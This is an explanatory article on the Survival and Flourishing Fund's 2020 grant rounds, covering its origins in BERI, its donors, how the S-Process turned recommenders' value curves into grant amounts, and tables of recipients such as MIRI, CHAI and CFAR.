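# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2020 grant rounds and their recipients

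## The fund, its donors and the 2019 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects grant applications and organises their evaluation for donors who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Much of the money goes to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. A large part of that work is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing such a disaster. In 2020 SFF ran two grant rounds, SFF-2020-H1 and SFF-2020-H2, named after the halves of the year. Its published recommendations for the two rounds total about $5.4 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, the programmer Jed McCaleb and SFF itself.

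SFF has little legal structure of its own. It describes itself as a "virtual fund", which in practice means a website, a changing group of outside assessors and an account at a separate charity. In 2020 it told applicants that volunteers ran it and that replies might be slow.

### From BERI to SFF

The fund grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that provides free services to university groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Tallinn's support for it totaled more than $7 million by July 2022, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour.

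In its early years BERI also passed Tallinn's money on to other organisations, but in the summer of 2019 it decided to stop. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, reposted the notice on 27 August. One or more separate teams would take over BERI's part in Tallinn's grants to charities, and Critch would oversee the change and probably go on advising Tallinn. BERI kept the individual grants tied to its university collaborations, and had not yet decided whether to seek Tallinn's money for another open competition for individuals like the one it held in autumn 2018.

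SFF succeeded BERI's programme for grants to organisations, which gave it approximately $2 million in 2019 from money Tallinn had donated. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 9 September 2019) described the new fund as taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking. By the time SFF invited applications for its first 2020 round, it had taken over most of it. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, since the donor and the person in charge of the transition were the same.

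### The people

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, best known as a co-creator of Skype. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile for Fortune, Kahn (2020) judged that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address that danger. Tallinn co-founded two of the organisations that SFF's early rounds supported, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024, the pledge's final year, he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million, and his donations funded $51 million of grants (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). The sums were far smaller at the time of the 2019 and 2020 rounds.

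McCaleb also made his money in cryptocurrency. He created Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange that he sold in 2011, and co-founded Ripple and Stellar, two digital payment networks. He was not a donor in SFF's 2019 rounds. The two Funders (SFF's term for donors whose money a round distributes) at the end of 2019 were Tallinn and SFF itself, whose starting money also came from Tallinn. McCaleb joined in 2020 and was the first named Funder with a separate fortune.

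Critch is a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley. By SFF's account, he established the fund with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process, or "Simulation Process", which computes grant amounts from numerical judgements by the donors and their advisers. He had also been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, both of which later received money through SFF.

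### Why SFF could pay only charities

SFF keeps its own money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity in California. A donor to a DAF pays money into an account at a public charity and can claim the tax deduction immediately. The money then belongs to the charity. The donor may recommend where it should go, and the charity's staff check the recommendation and make the payment. This is why SFF's term for its grants, "recommendations", is fairly literal, at least for its own share.

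The arrangement also limits who can receive the money. US law taxes the host charity if a DAF pays an individual, and grants to bodies that are not charities bring extra supervision duties. SFF therefore required a receiving charity, a legally registered charity that takes the money, sometimes on behalf of a project it hosts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required this charity to have 501(c)(3) status, the ordinary US tax exemption for charities, or to show that it was the foreign equivalent. Applicants had to give the charity's tax number, link to proof of its status, and state whether it had already agreed to administer the grant. SFF warned that payments outside the United States and Britain might be harder to make.

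A project without its own charity could still apply if it found a host. In the last quarter of 2019, the writer Jason Crawford was listed for $20,000 through the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The choice of recipient organisation was largely administrative. For example, the third-quarter grant for Cambridge's risk centre went to the university itself, while the centre's fourth-quarter grants went through Cambridge in America, a US charity that raises money for the university.

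People with no host had to seek funding elsewhere, and SFF referred them to a sister project, Survival and Flourishing (SAF), for smaller individual grants. According to the EA Forum, the two share a mission and leadership but have no formal link.

### MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong 2.0

Three neighbouring organisations in Berkeley, California, recur throughout SFF's early lists, and the receiving-charity rule makes them easy to confuse.

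The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its staff were among the first to work full time on preventing AI systems more intelligent than people from acting against human interests, and their work was mostly mathematical and theoretical. MIRI is listed in SFF's 2019 rounds as the receiving charity for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on how and when advanced AI might arrive, but it received no grant for its own work.

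The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Many participants went on to work on AI risk, and donors in the field have generally valued CFAR for that at least as much as for the workshops.

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its activity had fallen sharply by the mid-2010s. A small team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site as LessWrong 2.0 and opened it to the public in 2017. The team had no charity of its own, so CFAR hosted it and received its grants. The team later renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure, and SFF still listed CFAR as its receiving charity in the second half of 2021.

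In the third quarter of 2019, SFF listed $370,000 for CFAR, 42% of the round's total, but $260,000 of that was for LessWrong 2.0. Adding up payments by receiving charity therefore overstates CFAR's own support.

### The third quarter of 2019

SFF's first listed round, SFF-2019-Q3, has six grants totalling $880,000. The largest, $280,000, was for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careors that might do a lot of good. LessWrong 2.0 came next with $260,000, then the Future of Life Institute with $130,000 and CFAR with $110,000. The other two grants were $60,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and $40,000 for Cambridge's centre.

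It is unclear how SFF arrived at these amounts. The heading above the full list of grants on its website attributes them all to the S-Process and the Initiative Committee, a separate channel for SFF grants. But that heading covers seven years of grants, up to 2026, so it is weak evidence of how one early round worked. The earliest known announcement that describes the S-Process is from the following quarter's round.

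The $880,000 may not be the whole round either. For the fourth quarter, the website's full list includes only the grants from SFF's own account, not Tallinn's, which were the larger share. If SFF compiled the third-quarter list the same way, any grants Tallinn made alongside it would be missing too.

### The fourth quarter of 2019

The next round is much better documented. Habryka's September notice gave a planned total of $1 million to $2 million and a deadline of 4 October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists grants totalling $2.01 million, just above that range, with $920,000 from SFF and $1.09 million from Tallinn.

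Six people served as Recommenders, who read the applications and state how valuable money would be to each applicant. Five agreed to be named: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. The sixth stayed anonymous. The round's recommendations included $200,000 for CFAR, which Critch had co-founded and which hosted a team run by Habryka. SFF did not state a recusal rule in the announcement or publish the individual assessments, so outsiders cannot tell what part, if any, Critch or Habryka played in setting that figure.

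The table shows the published amounts for both rounds, in thousands of dollars.

| Organisation | Q3, SFF | Q4, SFF | Q4, Tallinn | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80,000 Hours | 280 | 40 | 70 | 390 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 110 | 150 | 50 | 310 |
| Longevity Research Institute | – | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | 260 | – | – | 260 |
| Ought | – | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Median Group | – | 50 | 120 | 170 |
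| Topos Institute | – | – | 150 | 150 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | – | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Future of Life Institute | 130 | – | – | 130 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 40 | 50 | 20 | 110 |
| AI Impacts | – | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Optimizing Awakening and Kindness | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 60 | 30 | – | 90 |
| APPG for Future Generations | – | – | 80 | 80 |
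| Charter Cities Institute | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| Modeling Cooperation | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| The Future Society | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Earth Law Center | – | 30 | – | 30 |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society | – | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Jason Crawford | – | – | 20 | 20 |
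| **Total** | **880** | **920** | **1,090** | **2,890** |

The fourth-quarter round supported work well beyond AI. Its largest combined recommendation was $300,000 for research on ageing, followed by $250,000 for Ought, a nonprofit building tools that use machine learning to help people reason. Another $100,000 was for a meditation project. The two Funders also disagreed a good deal. Nine of the round's twenty recipients received money from both, in varying proportions. Tallinn gave $130,000 and SFF $10,000 to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, while SFF gave more than twice as much as Tallinn to AI Impacts. Each Funder could weight the Recommenders differently and adjust the amounts at the end, so the same assessments could lead to quite different grants.

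A grant's inclusion in these figures does not confirm that it was paid. SFF warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that others might be added later. Any Recommender could also veto the round's public endorsement of a grant, which would keep it out of the announcement even if a Funder still paid it.

### Where the rest of SFF's money came from

By the end of 2019, SFF had listed $1.8 million of grants from its own account, nearly all of the roughly $2 million it had received from BERI. It listed another $1.3 million for 2020, for a total of $3.1 million.

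The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) names SFF as the source of a $218,000 grant for a programme at Oxford, but the full list on the website gives the source as "SAF". Without that grant, the total is still about $2.9 million. Cancelled grants could in principle explain the gap, but only if about a third of the $3.1 million went unpaid.

The source of the additional money is not known. SFF calls the BERI grant its initial funding and names no later contribution to its account. Impala's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page in a commercial directory of grantmakers, lists $2.5 million in grants from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which would fit a second, smaller transfer. But the directory gives no dates or purposes for that money, and the foundation holds accounts for many other donors. A further gift from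 Tallinn is the obvious guess, but no document supports it. Even if all $2.5 million went to SFF before the end of 2020, about $600,000 of the listed grants would remain unexplained.

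## How the S-Process set grant amounts, and what changed after 2019

In the S-Process, each Recommender in effect controls a share of the money, which goes to the applications that Recommender values most. Recommenders do not vote on each grant. In 2020 SFF ran the calculation on a spreadsheet and published only an outline of it. Most of the finer detail comes from people who took part in other rounds or worked on the app that replaced the spreadsheet, so it may not match 2020 exactly.

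### Applications

Organisations had until 5 September 2020 to apply for H2 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which planned to pay it out in December. On the application form, SFF asked for a "base amount" that the organisation was fairly confident of using over at least a year. Applicants could add an "ambitious" request for a larger sum with a less certain plan. They also stated whether they would accept less than the base amount, and how their plans would change if, for example, they got half of it.

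SFF also asked applicants how much money they already had, where else they were seeking funds, and who had turned them down. It asked about "conspicuously absent" funders, meaning past supporters who had stopped or reduced their funding. It encouraged applicants to state their confidence in their spending plans as percentages.

These questions suit a process that sets grant amounts, because a Recommender judging what another $50,000 would do needs to know what the organisation would do without it. Applicants also had to acknowledge that SFF might offer them a sum "considerably different" from their request.

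The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) referred applicants to Tallinn's published priorities and SFF's own mission for guidance on what the money should achieve. It did not mention McCaleb, who became one of the round's three Funders.

### How Recommenders put a value on money

A marginal value function is a curve that gives the value of one more dollar to an organisation, depending on how much it has already received. The curve normally slopes downward. The first $50,000 might let a small group keep its only researcher, while the fifth $50,000 might go unspent.

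In H2, Recommenders specified these curves for the applications and adjusted them as they talked to each other. A participant in an earlier round later recalled, while warning that the memory might be faulty, that an evaluator entered up to three numbers per application: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would have no value, and optionally how much the line between those two points should bend. This account fits SFF's 2020 form, in which SFF told applicants to expect an evaluation of "one to three numbers" from each reviewer who chose to assess them.

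If v₀ is the value of the first dollar and L is the amount at which further money becomes useless, the simplest curve is a straight line:

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/L), and zero once x exceeds L.

With v₀ = 10 and L = $100,000, the first dollar is worth 10. After the organisation has received $50,000, the next dollar is worth 5.

The later app rejects curves that rise at any point. By the second half of 2021 it also included an imaginary organisation called "hold", which Recommenders could fund if they thought the Funders should keep some money for a later round. It is unclear whether the 2020 spreadsheet had either feature.

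The 2021 Recommenders held several meetings, some of them hours long, and used software that showed where they disagreed most. They could change their numbers until near the end of the third main meeting. SFF has not published a comparable schedule for 2020.

### From values to dollars

Each Funder likewise specified curves for the value of letting each Recommender direct one more dollar. A Funder who trusted one Recommender's judgement more could start that person's curve higher, but the curve would still fall as the Recommender's share grew. With all the curves in one spreadsheet, Funders and Recommenders could see how the grants would change under many different ways of delegating the money. The name "Simulation Process" comes from these simulations.

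The rule for computing the grants is that each budget goes wherever its holder values the next dollar most. Take a single Funder. Let wᵣ(mᵣ) be the value the Funder places on giving Recommender r another dollar when r has already directed mᵣ dollars. Let vᵣᵢ(xᵢ) be the value Recommender r places on another dollar for organisation i, which has already received xᵢ dollars from everyone in the round. The calculation repeats these steps:

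1. Find the Recommender r with the highest wᵣ(mᵣ).
2. Find the organisation i with the highest vᵣᵢ(xᵢ) for that Recommender.
3. Add a small sum Δ to both mᵣ and xᵢ, then start again, until the Funder's budget runs out.

The two-stage choice and the $1,000 step come from the same participant's recollection. A Recommender from late 2021 also described $1,000 steps, but said the Recommenders took automated turns. SFF's 2020 documents confirm the two sets of curves but not the order of the turns or the step size.

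When no one else is funding the same organisations, a Recommender's money ends up divided so that the next dollar has the same value at every organisation it funds. In symbols, vᵣᵢ(xᵢ) = λᵣ for every organisation i that Recommender r funds, and vᵣᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ λᵣ for the rest.

The 2020 lists suggest that at least two of the Funders had fixed budgets. SFF's recommendations add up to exactly $650,000 in each round, and McCaleb's to exactly $250,000. SFF's H2 total is $650,000 only if it includes the Oxford grant that the full list on the website attributes to "SAF", so that grant probably counted against SFF's budget, whichever account paid it.

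### A worked example

Suppose a Funder has $100,000 and consults two Recommenders, A and B, about three organisations, X, Y and Z. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and values never go below zero.

The Funder values delegating another dollar to A at 12 − a/10 and to B at 10 − b/10, where a and b are the amounts, in thousands of dollars, that each has already directed. These values are equal when A has $60,000 and B has $40,000, so the budget splits that way.

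A values X at 10 − x/10 and Y at 6 − y/10, and sees no value in Z. A's first $40,000 goes to X, because it takes that much to lower X's value from 10 to Y's starting value of 6. The other $20,000 splits evenly between X and Y. X ends with $50,000 and Y with $10,000, and A values the next dollar to either at 5.

B values Z at 8 − z/10 and X at 2 − x/10, and sees no value in Y. B gives all $40,000 to Z, because even the last dollar there is worth about 4 to B, more than any dollar given to X would be.

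| Organisation | A's first-dollar value | B's first-dollar value | Grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 10 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | $40,000 |

If grants required support from both Recommenders, only X would qualify, and B sees no use in giving it more than $20,000. Half of the money goes to organisations that one of the two Recommenders considers worthless. SFF intended this, and explained in its Q4 2019 and H2 2020 announcements that the process favours grants that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the resulting list does not represent the group's "average" opinion.

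Averaging the two Recommenders' values in a spreadsheet would produce fairly similar grants in this case, about $53,000 for X, $13,000 for Y and $33,000 for Z. But averaging gives more influence to a Recommender who exaggerates. If A multiplied every value by ten, X would get $70,000, Y would get $30,000 and Z would get nothing. Under the S-Process, the same exaggeration would not change the grants, because A's values only determine how A's own share is divided.

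Recommenders still have some reason to be strategic. A Recommender who expects others to fund a favourite organisation could rate it lower and save the money for something else.

### Final adjustments and the veto

As in Q4 2019, Funders in H2 2020 could make "some final adjustments" to the computed amounts. SFF has not published the figures from before and after this step, so outsiders cannot infer the Recommenders' values from a grant.

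Funders were also free to ignore the result. They could talk to Recommenders outside the process and make grants it had not endorsed.

As in 2019, each Recommender could also veto the public endorsement of a grant. In the example, if B vetoed Y, the published list would show only $50,000 for X and $40,000 for Z, but the Funder could still give Y its $10,000. The list therefore omits the grants that a Recommender objected to most strongly.

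SFF promised that all grants from its own money would eventually appear on its homepage, though without the S-Process label if a Recommender had vetoed them. It made no such promise for Tallinn's or McCaleb's grants. In 2020, the published grants from SFF and from McCaleb each added up to round numbers. This is some evidence that none were hidden, because a missing grant would probably have left the total short of a round number. Tallinn's totals were not round, so they can't be checked this way.

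The veto was still in place in the first half of 2021. SFF later took a more open approach to disagreement. The list in its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* included controversial grants that some Recommenders wished to disendorse publicly.

### What changed after 2019

The biggest change in 2020 was that McCaleb joined as a third Funder, adding another budget and another set of judgements about which Recommenders to trust. The rounds also grew. The forum notice *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March* gave a planned total of $0.8 million to $1.5 million for H1, and SFF expected to distribute $2.5 million to $3 million in H2. The published recommendations exceeded the planned range in both rounds.

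The table compares the two 2020 rounds with the rounds just before and after them. The 2021 column draws on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

| | Q4 2019 | H1 2020 | H2 2020 | H1 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Tallinn, SFF | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | Tallinn, McCaleb |
| Recommenders | 6 | not found | 6 | 6 |
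| Publicly named | 5 | not found | 2 | 4 |
| Amounts in multiples of | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| LessWrong on the list | no | yes | no | yes |

The two named Recommenders in H2 were Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who had co-founded Arbital, a website for explaining ideas collaboratively. Both had also served in Q4 2019. The other four H2 Recommenders did not agree to be named, so outsiders cannot tell how many were new. The number of named Recommenders had fallen from five to two, but it rose in the next round, when four of the six agreed to be named.

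A search did not turn up the names of the H1 Recommenders, but this doesn't show that they were anonymous. A catalogue summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* mentions the three Funders, the spreadsheet and the final adjustments, but not who the Recommenders were.

The grant amounts also became more precise in the second half of 2020. In H1, as in 2019, every listed amount was a multiple of $10,000, but H2 included amounts such as $13,000 and $779,000. SFF may have calculated grants in smaller steps or rounded the results less. Later accounts describe steps of $1,000, which would fit the first explanation, but they don't show when SFF introduced them.

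SFF described the procedure more fully in H2 2020 than it had in 2019. In its Q4 2019 announcement, SFF explained that the Funders' weights for the Recommenders came from the Funders' own curves, but it did not mention discussions among the Recommenders. In the H2 2020 announcement, it added that Recommenders revised their curves through discussion and that Funders adjusted theirs too.

This was probably not a new stage in the process, because in the 2019 announcement SFF already gave Recommenders permission to share "both initial and final versions" of their input documents, which implies that they could revise them. The change from "marginal utility" to "marginal value" seems to be only a change in wording. Similarly, SFF replaced "spreadsheet" with "table" and "app" in the first 2021 announcement, but the rest of the description stayed almost the same.

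In 2020, SFF continued to let Recommenders publish their own numbers if they protected applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. SFF accepted that this might help someone work out what the other Recommenders had entered, and asked people not to try. On the H2 form, it also invited applicants to let reviewers publish their scores and written evaluations. SFF itself did not publish a full set of scores or evaluations.

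### Conflicts of interest

Most people who know enough to assess small organisations working on existential risk also know the people who run them, and some run one themselves. Habryka led LessWrong while serving as a Recommender in Q4 2019 and H2 2020. LessWrong is not on the list of recommendations for either round, but it is on the lists for the rounds immediately before them, Q3 2019 and H1 2020. CFAR, the charity that hosted LessWrong, received recommendations for its own general support in both rounds that Habryka helped assess.

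SFF gave no reason for LessWrong's absence, and the published list would look the same after a recusal, a veto, an unsuccessful application or no application. The pattern ended in the first half of 2021, when Habryka was again a named Recommender and LessWrong received the second-largest recommendation of the round, $1,055,000 from Tallinn. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, was also a named Recommender in that round, and the list includes a combined $303,000 for AI Impacts from Tallinn and McCaleb.

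SFF's announcement for H2 2020 included no conflict-of-interest rule. Four of the six Recommenders are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had ties to an applicant. SFF may already have had some policy, since the participant who recalled the three numbers also remembered rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

A Recommender from the second half of 2021 described that round's conflict-of-interest rule more precisely. Recommenders looked through the applications and declared their conflicts, and the group voted on each declaration at its first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it, though other Recommenders could. The same Recommender thought recusal mattered less than one might expect, because an organisation needs only one enthusiastic supporter and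 someone else often steps in.

The effect of a recusal depends on how many other supporters the applicant has. In the worked example, if A had to withdraw from assessing X, X's $50,000 would go to A's second choice, Y, which would then get all $60,000 of A's money. B would still prefer Z, so X would get nothing.

An organisation has more chances to find another supporter in a larger group. Habryka was also a Recommender in the late 2021 round, where this rule applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $880,000 from that round for Lightcone Infrastructure, the new name of the LessWrong team.

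## Who was recommended how much in 2020

SFF's 2020 lists add up to $5,425,000 for 31 recipients, with $1,820,000 in H1 and $3,605,000 in H2. Four organisations were in both rounds: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and The Future Society.

The amounts for both rounds come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) full list of grants. *sff grants*, an older copy kept outside SFF, lists the same amount for every 2020 grant. SFF's homepage, in a copy stored by the Longterm Wiki, gives a rounded total of $5 million for the year.

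### The first half of the year

SFF took applications for H1 until March 2020. *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March* gave a maximum of $1.5 million, and the published list came to $320,000 more than that. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient, H1 | SFF | McCaleb | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LessWrong | 290 | 30 | 110 | 430 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 20 | 40 | 280 | 340 |
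| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | 120 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 80,000 Hours | 120 | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| The Future Society | – | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Future of Life Institute | 100 | 10 | 30 | 140 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Leverage Research | – | – | 80 | 80 |
| AI Impacts | – | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Milan Griffes | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| BERI/CSER Collaboration | – | – | 20 | 20 |
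| Metamorphic Group | – | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Convergence Analysis | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Foundation | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **650** | **250** | **920** | **1,820** |

LessWrong, the forum about reasoning and AI, had the largest total, two thirds of it from SFF's own money. MIRI's $340,000 came mostly from Tallinn. The third-largest recipient, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, develops methods and software for forecasting and for estimating uncertain quantities.

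The three Funders mostly supported the same organisations. Tallinn and McCaleb both backed all five organisations that SFF backed. Only $150,000 of the round, about 8%, went to recipients with a single Funder.

### The second half of the year

The H2 recommendations exceeded the top of SFF's estimate, $3 million, by $605,000. In both rounds, the total recommended was about a fifth above the top of the estimate.

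| Recipient, H2 | SFF | McCaleb | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | – | 779 | 779 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | – | – | 543 | 543 |
| Future of Life Institute | 23 | – | 347 | 370 |
| Topos Institute | – | 144 | 151 | 295 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 212 | 23 | 19 | 254 |
| Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute | 218 | – | 30 | 248 |
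| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | – | – | 247 | 247 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | – | 209 | 209 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | 56 | 69 | 125 |
| Median Group | – | – | 98 | 98 |
| Modeling Cooperation | – | – | 74 | 74 |
| Center for Innovative Governance Research | 58 | – | – | 58 |
| Rethink Priorities | – | – | 57 | 57 |
| The Center for Election Science | 44 | – | – | 44 |
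| RadicalxChange Foundation | – | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| The Future Society | 37 | – | – | 37 |
| Generation Pledge | 37 | – | – | 37 |
| The Roots of Progress | – | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Center for Applied Utilitarianism | 21 | – | – | 21 |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Effective Thesis | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **650** | **250** | **2,705** | **3,605** |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, was recommended $779,000, the year's largest recommendation from a single Funder. That and MIRI's $543,000 made up 37% of the round.

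Although H2 was twice the size of H1, the median total per recipient fell from $110,000 to $74,000, because H2's longer list of recipients included many small grants as well as a few very large ones.

### Who paid

The whole increase came from Tallinn, whose total rose from $920,000 in H1 to $2,705,000 in H2, while SFF's and McCaleb's totals stayed the same. His share rose from half to three quarters. Over the year, he accounted for $3,625,000, SFF for $1,300,000 and McCaleb for $500,000.

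SFF did not explain why the rounds exceeded its estimates. The H2 estimate may have left out McCaleb, whom the call for applications did not mention. Even without his $250,000, though, H1 would have come to $1.57 million and H2 to $3.355 million, both above the planned range. Tallinn's budget was probably the flexible one, since the other two did not change.

The Funders' choices overlapped much less in H2. Recipients with only one Funder accounted for 62% of the money, up from 8% in H1. CFAR was the only organisation that all three Funders supported. McCaleb put more than half of his money into the Topos Institute, and SFF put two thirds of its money into CFAR and the Oxford scholars' programme.

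This may reflect growing disagreement, but the S-Process can also lead Funders who agree to recommend different amounts. A large grant from Tallinn lowers the value of giving the same organisation more money, which could leave the other two Funders with little reason to add to it. The final amounts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### The year's largest recipients

MIRI had the largest total over the two rounds, with $883,000, or 16% of the year's recommendations. All but $60,000 of that came from Tallinn. CHAI followed with $779,000, then the Future of Life Institute with $510,000, LessWrong with $430,000 and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with $349,000. These five accounted for 54% of the money.

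CFAR's own total was $254,000, all in H2. It was also the receiving charity for LessWrong's $430,000 in H1, so SFF listed $684,000 to it in all. MIRI's total rises to $943,000 if it includes the money MIRI received for AI Impacts. These larger totals are needed to compare SFF's lists with the charities' accounts, but the smaller ones are better for judging what the Recommenders chose to support.

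Several of the largest H2 recipients had ties to Andrew Critch, who established SFF. Critch was a research scientist at CHAI, had co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and CFAR, and had been a research fellow at MIRI. These four organisations received $1,823,000, about half of the round. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, received another $370,000. Only a few organisations did this kind of work in 2020, so considerable overlap was likely. But outsiders cannot tell whether Critch was one of the unnamed H2 Recommenders.

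The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, supports much of the same work as SFF, so its grants give a sense of scale. EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for MIRI, $100,000 for 80,000 Hours and $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to do the most good. SFF's 2020 lists have far more for MIRI, $180,000 for 80,000 Hours and $57,000 for Rethink Priorities. *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) lists $75,000 for CHAI, less than a tenth of the amount from Tallinn.

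### What kinds of work the money was for

SFF did not sort its grants by field, so the grouping below is approximate, especially for organisations that work on several risks. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Kind of work | H1 | H2 | Year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical AI safety and research on AI's future | 400 | 1,322 | 1,722 |
| Existential and catastrophic risk in general | 320 | 1,297 | 1,617 |
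| Reasoning and forecasting | 630 | 254 | 884 |
| Careers, giving and research in effective altruism | 180 | 130 | 310 |
| Mathematics | – | 295 | 295 |
| AI policy and cooperation | 160 | 131 | 291 |
| Political institutions and progress | – | 176 | 176 |
| Other | 130 | – | 130 |
| **Total** | **1,820** | **3,605** | **5,425** |

The first group is MIRI, CHAI and AI Impacts. Their grants and the AI policy grants, which were all specifically for AI work, add up to $2,013,000, or 37% of the year's total. AI's true share is higher, since the Future of Life Institute and several others in the second group also worked on AI.

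The AI policy group consists of the think tank The Future Society; the conference on AI, Ethics and Society; and Modeling Cooperation, which builds models of competition between AI developers.

The general-risk group is more varied. It includes a small think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and two small research organisations, Convergence Analysis and Median Group. BERI received $247,000 for its own support and $20,000 for its collaboration with Cambridge's risk centre. Several grants helped universities bring people into the field. The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave early-career researchers paid time to find useful questions to work on, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative supported students and faculty interested in these risks. The Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity set up to support the Oxford institute, received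 $10,000 from McCaleb.

Reasoning and forecasting received 35% of the money in H1 and 7% in H2, while the share for technical AI safety and research on AI's future rose from 22% to 37%. This is partly because LessWrong and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute were not on the H2 list, and CHAI was not on the H1 list. Without a list of applicants, it's hard to say whether the Recommenders' priorities changed.

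The Topos Institute has its own row because its work is unusual. It studies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate to each other, and applies it to complex systems. It was recommended $295,000, the fourth-largest total in H2.

One unusual entry is $30,000 from Tallinn to Johns Hopkins University for "Milan Griffes to pursue an MHS in Mental Health" (a Master of Health Science). SFF could not pay individuals, but the university, as a charity, could receive the money for Griffes's degree.

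Metamorphic Group was a company, and its $20,000 went through a charity called Children, Families, and Communities. SFF's list does not describe Metamorphic Group's work. Leverage Research, which received $80,000 from Tallinn, had spent most of the 2010s on psychology and had recently turned to studying how new sciences begin.

The grants for political institutions were all in H2. The Center for Election Science campaigns for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. The Center for Innovative Governance Research is the legal name of the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own business laws and regulations as a way to reduce poverty. Both grants came entirely from SFF's own money. RadicalxChange develops new methods of voting and of funding public goods. The Roots of Progress is Jason Crawford's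 project on the history of technology and industry, which SFF listed under his name in 2019.

SFF did not publish its reasons for individual grants, so readers have to infer how these projects relate to humanity's long-term survival. One possible link is that better government might help a society handle dangerous technology. The S-Process made such grants easier, because an application needed only one enthusiastic Recommender.

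Most of the effective altruism grants were small. 80,000 Hours received $180,000 in H1. In H2, recipients besides Rethink Priorities included Effective Thesis, which helps students choose socially useful research topics, and Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to large fortunes to give away part of their inheritance. The Center for Applied Utilitarianism received $21,000, but SFF's list does not describe its work.

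### How to read the lists

The lists record recommendations, and some of the money may never have been paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned of this in 2019 and again in its H2 2020 announcement. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund stated in its September 2020 report that it had already paid every grant listed there.

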